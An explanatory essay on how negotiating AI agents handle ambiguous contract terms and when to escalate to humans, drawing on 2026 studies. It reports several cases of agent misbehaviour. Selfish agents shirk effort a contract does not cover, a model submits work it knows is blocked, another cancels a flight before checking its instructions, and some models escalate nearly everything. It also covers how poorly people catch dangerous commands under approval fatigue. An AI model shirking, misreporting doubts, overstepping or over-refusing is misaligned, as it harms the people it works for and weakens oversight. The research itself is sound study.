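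Making a contract more precise also costs money. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a lorry is destroyed by fire on the way, and that the resulting argument would cost the two companies $10,000. A clause about fires would save them $10 on average, so it is worth adding if negotiating it costs $1, but not if it costs $50. AI agents can draft such clauses very cheaply, so they should probably cover more contingencies than human negotiators do. There is still a limit, because each new clause is something else to bargain over and possibly misread.

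The economists Simon Grant, Jeff Kline and John Quiggin built a formal model around this trade-off. They assume that people with limited reasoning ability may interpret the same situation differently, so the parties can sincerely disagree about what even a carefully written contract requires. The parties foresee this when they choose their terms. Risk-averse parties may still accept an ambiguous contract, because sharing risk is worth some chance of a dispute. The model can also explain why parties agree in advance on a fixed payment for breach. In the sensor deal, a charge of $500 for each late day would spare the parties an argument about the cost of an idle factory, though they would still have to agree on what counts as late.

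All these arguments assume that both parties know what they are leaving open. A seller that hides its reading can't rely on them, because the buyer never chose to take the risk. Vagueness also doesn't reliably win people over, since Dong and colleagues found no sign that opposing groups gave more support to more ambiguous statements.

One way to tell the situations apart is to ask whether either party would be surprised to learn how the other reads the clause. If neither would be, because both knew about the difference and decided to deal with it later, they have accepted the ambiguity. If both would be surprised, they have a hidden disagreement. If only the buyer would be surprised, the seller is exploiting the difference.

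Commercial negotiators should still be careful about copying diplomats. Under section 20, parties who knowingly attach materially different meanings to their words may have no contract. It is safer to state explicitly that a term is open. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, accepts open terms if the parties meant to make a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. The parties can even leave out the price, which then defaults to a reasonable price at the time of delivery. The sensor agents could prevent either side from later claiming it was misled by writing, "The parties have not agreed who bears the loss if the carrier is at fault; an arbitrator will decide."

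An agent that notices an ambiguity and decides not to ask about it may also be taking on risk for its principal. Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party bears the risk of a mistake if it knew that its knowledge of the relevant facts was limited but treated it as sufficient. The section covers mistakes of fact, so it doesn't apply directly to the meaning of "delivered". But a buyer's agent that wrote "delivery terms unclear, proceeding anyway" would not have helped its principal's case.

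### What self-interested agents do with a gap

Even parties who understand every word the same way can't write a contract that covers everything. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, studied how language-model agents handle what a contract leaves out. In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both to contribute, but it provides no way to check whether they work hard.

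The researchers describe a contract as dividing all possible situations into groups. It can set a different rule for each group, but it must treat the situations within a group alike. If the best action varies within a group, no single rule can be right for all of it. They define the resulting loss under a set of rules M as

Δ(M) = E[W\* − W(M)],

where W\* is the largest possible total benefit, W(M) is the most that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under those rules, and E is the average over situations. Their theorem says that Δ(M) is always positive under certain conditions. One condition is that in some situations the best action isn't an equilibrium under any available rules, so the result follows almost immediately. The experiments say more about how models behave.

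Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played 27,000 one-shot games. In one set, based on the prisoner's dilemma, each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, but contracts couldn't cover effort. The table shows the average joint welfare score in these games, where 100 is the best.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
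|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| No instruction either way | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Enforcement made the selfish agents cooperate much more, but many of them kept to the contract and made little effort on what it didn't cover. When the researchers removed the hidden effort from the game, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under an enforced contract shrank from 60 points to 16, which could have been chance.

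The middle row complicates the paper's conclusion that agents need to care about each other's welfare. Agents with no special instruction did nearly as well as the group-minded ones once they had discussed a contract, even though nobody enforced it. Telling agents to be selfish caused most of the damage. This is a problem for negotiation, because "get us the best deal" is a natural instruction for a negotiating agent.

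None of these agents misread a term. Hidden effort is also harder to fix than an ambiguous word, which the sensor agents can fix in one message by replacing "delivered" with "at the factory by 11 March". But a seller that has noticed two readings is in much the same position as the selfish agents, because the contract allows a cheaper option and the other side bears the cost.

Huang and colleagues represent concern for others with a number, λ. An agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total, including its own. Suppose the seller's agent can speak up and pay $1,200 for the faster carrier, which removes a 40% chance that the buyer loses $5,000. Leaving aside any later dispute, its own payoff falls by $1,200 and the total rises by $800. It speaks up if

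−$1,200 + λ × $800 > 0,

which requires λ to be above 1.5.

Few sellers would choose an agent with that setting if it only cost them money. More might if buyers could verify the setting and preferred to trade with such agents. The researchers therefore call for ways to certify how cooperative an agent is. Without certification, a seller could advertise a considerate agent but use a selfish one.

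## When should a human decide?

An agent should hand a decision to a human (escalate) when the chance of a costly misreading, multiplied by the loss a review would prevent, is greater than the cost of the review. It should also escalate some decisions no matter how sure it is, such as whether to accept a term it has no authority to accept. The evidence on escalation comes from single models making predictions, agents doing coding and office tasks for simulated users, and people approving agents' actions. Nobody seems to have tested escalation by agents that negotiate with each other.

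### The basic rule

The formula for the value of a clarification question, p × d × L − c, also works for a review. Here p is the chance that the two sides still read a term differently after the agents have made their checks, L is the loss that a review would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. If the review exposes every mismatch, d is 1 and escalating is worthwhile when

p > c/L.

In the sensor order, the buyer's agent still estimated a 2.4% chance of a mismatch after the seller's reassuring answer about 16 March. Suppose a review by the factory manager costs $200. With $5,000 at stake, the threshold is 200/5,000, or 4%, so the agent should sign. It accepts an expected loss of about $120 to avoid spending $200. If a late delivery would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%. The expected loss is then about $1,200, so the agent should call the manager.

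The agent should apply the rule to the contract as a whole. If ten terms each carry an independent 1% chance of a $5,000 mismatch, no single term justifies a $200 review. But the chance of at least one mismatch is 9.6%, so one $200 review that covers all ten is worthwhile.

The rule assumes that the human can settle the matter. If the manager would catch only half of the mismatches, the threshold doubles to 8%. Nadeem Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a version for a reviewer who can be wrong. The agent escalates when

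b < q − c/L,

where b is the chance that the agent is right and q is the chance that the reviewer is. Shaikh wrote this for a small model that hands work to a larger one, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. With $50,000 at stake and a manager who is right 99% of the time, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 98.6% sure, and here it is 97.6% sure. If the manager is right only 97% of the time, even a free review would make things worse, assuming that the manager's answer simply replaces the agent's.

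A person helps only if they have information or powers that the agent lacks. The manager knows when the factory needs the sensors, but knows no better than the agent what the seller meant by "delivered". The manager could, however, phone the seller, insist on a written arrival date, or decide to accept 16 March after all.

The rule also assumes that the agent's probability is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a 2.4% chance of a mismatch, there is one about 2.4% of the time. The 2.4% depends on a guess that one seller in five would read the clause differently. If more than about 29% of sellers would, the remaining risk is above 4%, and even the $5,000 deal needs a review.

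### Whether models escalate at the right time

*Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that if a calibrated agent escalates whenever its chance of being right falls below a threshold, the only threshold that minimises expected cost is 1 − c/L. This is the basic rule restated in terms of the chance of being right, so the buyer's agent should sign only if it is at least 96% sure, or 99.6% when $50,000 is at stake.

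DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of real decisions and behaviour. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task used moral dilemmas. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests the prompt included a clue and its accuracy, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They could estimate how reliable a prediction had to be before each model would act on it by comparing clues of different accuracy.

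GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the clue was 53% accurate, and Qwen3.5-9B did so at 56%. That threshold was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. On the fitted trend, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would have escalated most cases even with a perfect clue. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. These prompts didn't mention costs, so no threshold was correct, but a company that switched its negotiator from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini could get far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

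DiSorbo and Ju then removed the clues and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of comments. Such errors change the level of risk at which a model escalates. If the buyer's agent overestimates its chance of being right by four points, it will escalate only when the real risk is above 8%, not 4%.

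DiSorbo and Ju tested whether instructions help by telling two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Under that instruction, a model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. They also let the models reason for longer.

| Change to the prompt or settings | Correct escalation decisions, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct escalation decisions, GPT-5-mini |
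|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. After Qwen3.5-9B learned from worked examples of reading the accuracy from the clue and calculating the expected cost, it made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the training left out. But without a clue, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct at the four-to-one cost ratio.

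So the training taught the model arithmetic that ordinary software could do. Nobody tells a negotiator how likely a seller is to mean handover. A company could estimate that likelihood by tracking how often a clause led to a dispute after the other side had given a reassuring answer, although the count would leave out mismatches that never caused trouble.

### Asking too much and asking too little

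An agent that sends every clause to a person will miss nothing, but it won't save anyone any work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents both for asking needless questions and for failing to ask necessary ones. It adds 1,131 "blockers", gaps that an agent can't fill without asking, to 300 coding and database tasks. About 36% were ambiguous requests, such as a search for "countries in the Middle East" that didn't define the region. The rest were missing or contradictory information.

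The score, Ask-F1, combines the share of blockers that the agent resolves with the share of its questions that address a blocker. An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers but asks 50 questions, 8% of which are relevant, scores 14.5%.

Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out what to ask. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A company that relies on its negotiator to report doubts should therefore check what the negotiator does after writing "delivery terms unclear".

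Many blockers appeared only after the agent started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A negotiator may similarly need to check for ambiguity again just before signing, after it has seen the seller's shipping terms.

Newer models do much better. By early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%, but Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. They show that the best models now get most of the answers they need, but they don't measure how many pointless questions the models ask.

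The instructions an agent gets about asking questions also matter. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial coding agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions. Detailed guidance on asking raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but raised Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Codex improved when told that it must ask, and Claude Code improved when the instructions stopped it from skipping questions that the existing code seemed to answer. A negotiator told to "ask if the contract doesn't settle the point" can likewise skip a question by deciding that the contract does settle it.

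Every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, so it can't test whether an agent proceeds without asking when nothing is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one version of each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as an ambiguous instruction or conflicting evidence. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. None of the 17 is among the leading models of late 2026.

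### Stopping before the step that can't be undone

Some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests recognised the problem only after they had acted. One agent cancelled a flight before it noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller with no flight. A buyer's agent would make the same mistake if it signed the sensor order and then reported that "delivered" was unclear. Software can prevent this by blocking an acceptance until the agent has recorded the result of its checks.

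The decision to escalate should depend on how much a human can still change, not on risk alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the intervention advantage. Suppose an agent alerts the manager only when the chance of a dispute passes 10%. On 1 March the chance is 2.4%, so the agent stays silent. By 12 March the sensors have not arrived and the chance is far above 10%, so the agent alerts the manager, but the contract is already signed and the other suppliers are no longer available. Escalating early is therefore more valuable when a step can't be reversed.

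Shaikh treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting to call a human can be worthwhile because the next piece of evidence may settle the matter cheaply. Before the buyer's agent has asked the seller anything, the risk of a mismatch is 20%, well above the 4% threshold. Calling the manager at once would cost $200, but asking the seller first would cost an average of $150, made up of $50 for the question and $100 in losses from mismatches it misses.

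With $50,000 at stake, the agent will probably need the manager even after asking the seller. Asking the seller and then calling the manager if the answer is reassuring costs an average of $214, slightly more than going straight to the manager. But that comparison is valid only if the manager could settle the matter without the seller's answer, so the agent should still ask the seller first.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can get much of the benefit of help while asking for it only occasionally. A small model carried out simulated household tasks and passed a step to a larger model whenever its uncertainty was high. The small model, Qwen3-80B, succeeded 68% of the time alone and 81% with help from GPT-5.2, which succeeded 78% of the time alone. Deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model. But the small model still reached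 77% when it passed steps at random, so most of the gain came from having help at all and less from choosing when to ask. Random help is much less useful for a contract, which has one decisive moment, the acceptance.

### Decisions to escalate at any probability

The buyer's agent may be 99% sure that the manager would pay $51,200 for guaranteed arrival by 11 March, but if its limit is $50,000, it has no authority to agree. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to every action an agent takes, arguing that each should be traceable to the user's request and its context, and that an agent is misaligned if it arbitrarily picks one reading of an unclear request. In one example, a user asks an agent to "handle" pending payment requests and it pays them, although the user might have wanted to reject them.

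The system checks whether the agent has chosen a suitable tool, whether the details have a source, and whether the request supports only one interpretation. Across 11 models, simply asking a model to judge each action gave an error rate on misaligned actions of 44.3% on one benchmark and 32.4% on another. The system reduced these rates to 2.1% and 18.7%. It also interrupted fewer successful tasks (13.0% against 31.2%). A check like this could catch a buyer's agent that accepts handover when the manager asked for the goods "within 10 days". It can't reveal what the seller means, because it compares the agent's action only with the buyer's instructions.

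A company can also set limits in advance for each type of decision, a practice Lin and colleagues call capability gating. It might let the agent accept any standard order under $5,000 but require approval for exclusivity, penalties or automatic renewal. These rules are crude, but they still work when the agent's confidence is wrong.

Sometimes two readings reflect different values. Suppose the contract requires the seller to pay its workers "fairly", which could mean the legal minimum wage or enough to live on. The agent can't learn which standard the buyer wants to endorse from more evidence about how people use the word. Models may already treat moral choices as a reason to ask. In DiSorbo and Ju's moral dilemmas, where a self-driving car must choose whom to save, six models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases. Several of them also escalated most cases in other tasks. The result for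 Qwen3.5-9B is stronger evidence, because it acted readily on the other tasks but still escalated about 70% of the dilemmas.

The basic rule fails when the loss has no limit, because c/L approaches zero as L grows. If the buyer promises to compensate the seller for any claim arising from the use of the sensors, nobody can calculate L. Averages also mislead when one bad outcome could bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't benefit from the orders that went well. A human should decide whether to take on such a risk. The agent can also propose a cap on liability so that L can be calculated.

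The buyer's agent should normally escalate, too, if the seller refuses to explain a term. A refusal may be innocent, for example because company policy forbids it to interpret contracts. But it is still evidence. Suppose 5% of sellers that share the buyer's reading would refuse, and 30% of those that don't. Starting from a 20% chance of a mismatch, a refusal raises it to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 60%.

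The expected loss on the $5,000 order is then $3,000. The agent has also lost its easiest way to reduce the risk, but a manager can call a senior person at the seller or take the order elsewhere.

### Which human to ask

The buyer's principal, here the factory manager, can say what the buyer needs and what it will pay for. Asking the manager whether 16 March is acceptable takes one review and reveals nothing to the seller. This is the right choice when the agent is unsure of its instructions, or when it has found a difference between the two sides' interpretations and needs to know how much the buyer cares about it. But the manager can't say how the seller interprets the terms.

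Both principals should answer when the agents may agree with each other but not with their principals, as two copies of one model might. The agents can send the factory manager and the seller's sales manager the same case, such as sensors handed over on 12 March that arrive on the 16th, and collect their answers separately. Two reviews cost $400 instead of $200, so if only the buyer's $5,000 loss counts, the chance of a hidden disagreement must be at least 8%, rather than 4%, to justify them. The seller also has to cooperate, so asking both principals suits a large order or the first contract in a long relationship.

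A neutral human is useful when neither side wants to reveal its answer first, or when the two sides openly disagree about what a term normally means in their trade. An experienced freight broker could explain how carriers and buyers use "delivered", or compare the two sides' private answers. But the broker can't know what either company wants, and can't decide for them unless both have agreed to accept the decision. For a small order, the broker's fee may exceed the loss from a misunderstanding.

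### What to put in the message

A manager who receives "Delivery terms may be ambiguous. Approve?" has to reconstruct the whole problem. The message should contain the clause, both readings, a case on which they differ, the stakes, and the options of amending, accepting or withdrawing. For the sensor order, the agent could write:

> The contract says "delivered within 10 days". I took this to mean that the sensors would arrive at our factory by Thursday 11 March. The seller has confirmed that it takes this to mean handing them to a carrier by Monday 15 March. If they leave on the 12th and reach us on the 16th, the seller will be on time, but our line will have stood idle, at a cost of about $5,000. You can amend the clause to require arrival by the 11th, for which the seller wants another $1,200. You can accept the seller's terms at $50,000. Or you can withdraw, and I will ask the other two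 suppliers. The offer is open until 4 p.m., and I won't sign without your answer.

The manager can decide from this message without opening the contract. The case is the most important part, because a manager who has always taken "delivered" to mean arrival might approve the clause alone without questioning it. The agent must also state whether the difference is confirmed or only suspected. If the seller has said it agrees and the agent still sees a 2.4% risk, the agent should ask "Should I insist on a written arrival date?", because there is no second reading for the manager to accept or reject.

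Poor handoffs to people can do more damage than a model's mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe research on safety-critical systems in which stale data, ambiguous handoffs and slow coordination contributed more to several failures than model error did.

### How often people are asked, and how well they check

The most detailed usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, 73% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Other reasons included clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval (11%). Claude did the classifying, and about half of the actions were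 in software engineering, so these figures are weak evidence about purchasing.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Relying on interruptions instead of approvals is a sensible way to supervise code, since most changes can be undone, but it works badly for a contract because nobody can interrupt an acceptance after the agent has sent it.

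People who must approve every action soon stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

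Anthropic used the study to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects, so ordinary users may be more careful. But even a much higher catch rate would undermine the simple rule. If a $200 review catches only 13.6% of mismatches, the risk needed to justify it against a $50,000 loss rises from 0.4% to 2.9%, so the 2.4% risk is no longer enough. A quick click costs far less than $200, but it leaves the company believing that somebody has checked the contract.

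The same Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. Plans may just contain more to object to, but the gap is still a reason to offer the manager a choice between 11 March and 15 March instead of an "Approve" button, and to send few messages. An automated check can confirm that the contract contains the agreed date and event, and refer an order to the manager only when it finds a problem the agent can't fix. Claude Code's automated check similarly returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

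Delay can cost more than the manager's time. Suppose the deal is worth $6,000 to the buyer and there is a 10% chance that the seller will find another customer while the manager is in a meeting. Waiting then has an expected cost of $600, which brings the total cost of the review to $800 and raises the threshold for a $5,000 loss to 16%. For a $50,000 loss, the threshold is 1.6%, so the agent should still wait. The agent can also ask the seller to hold the offer for a day, or accept subject to the manager's approval by a fixed time. If the seller charges $100 for this, that is much less than the $600 expected cost of risking the deal.
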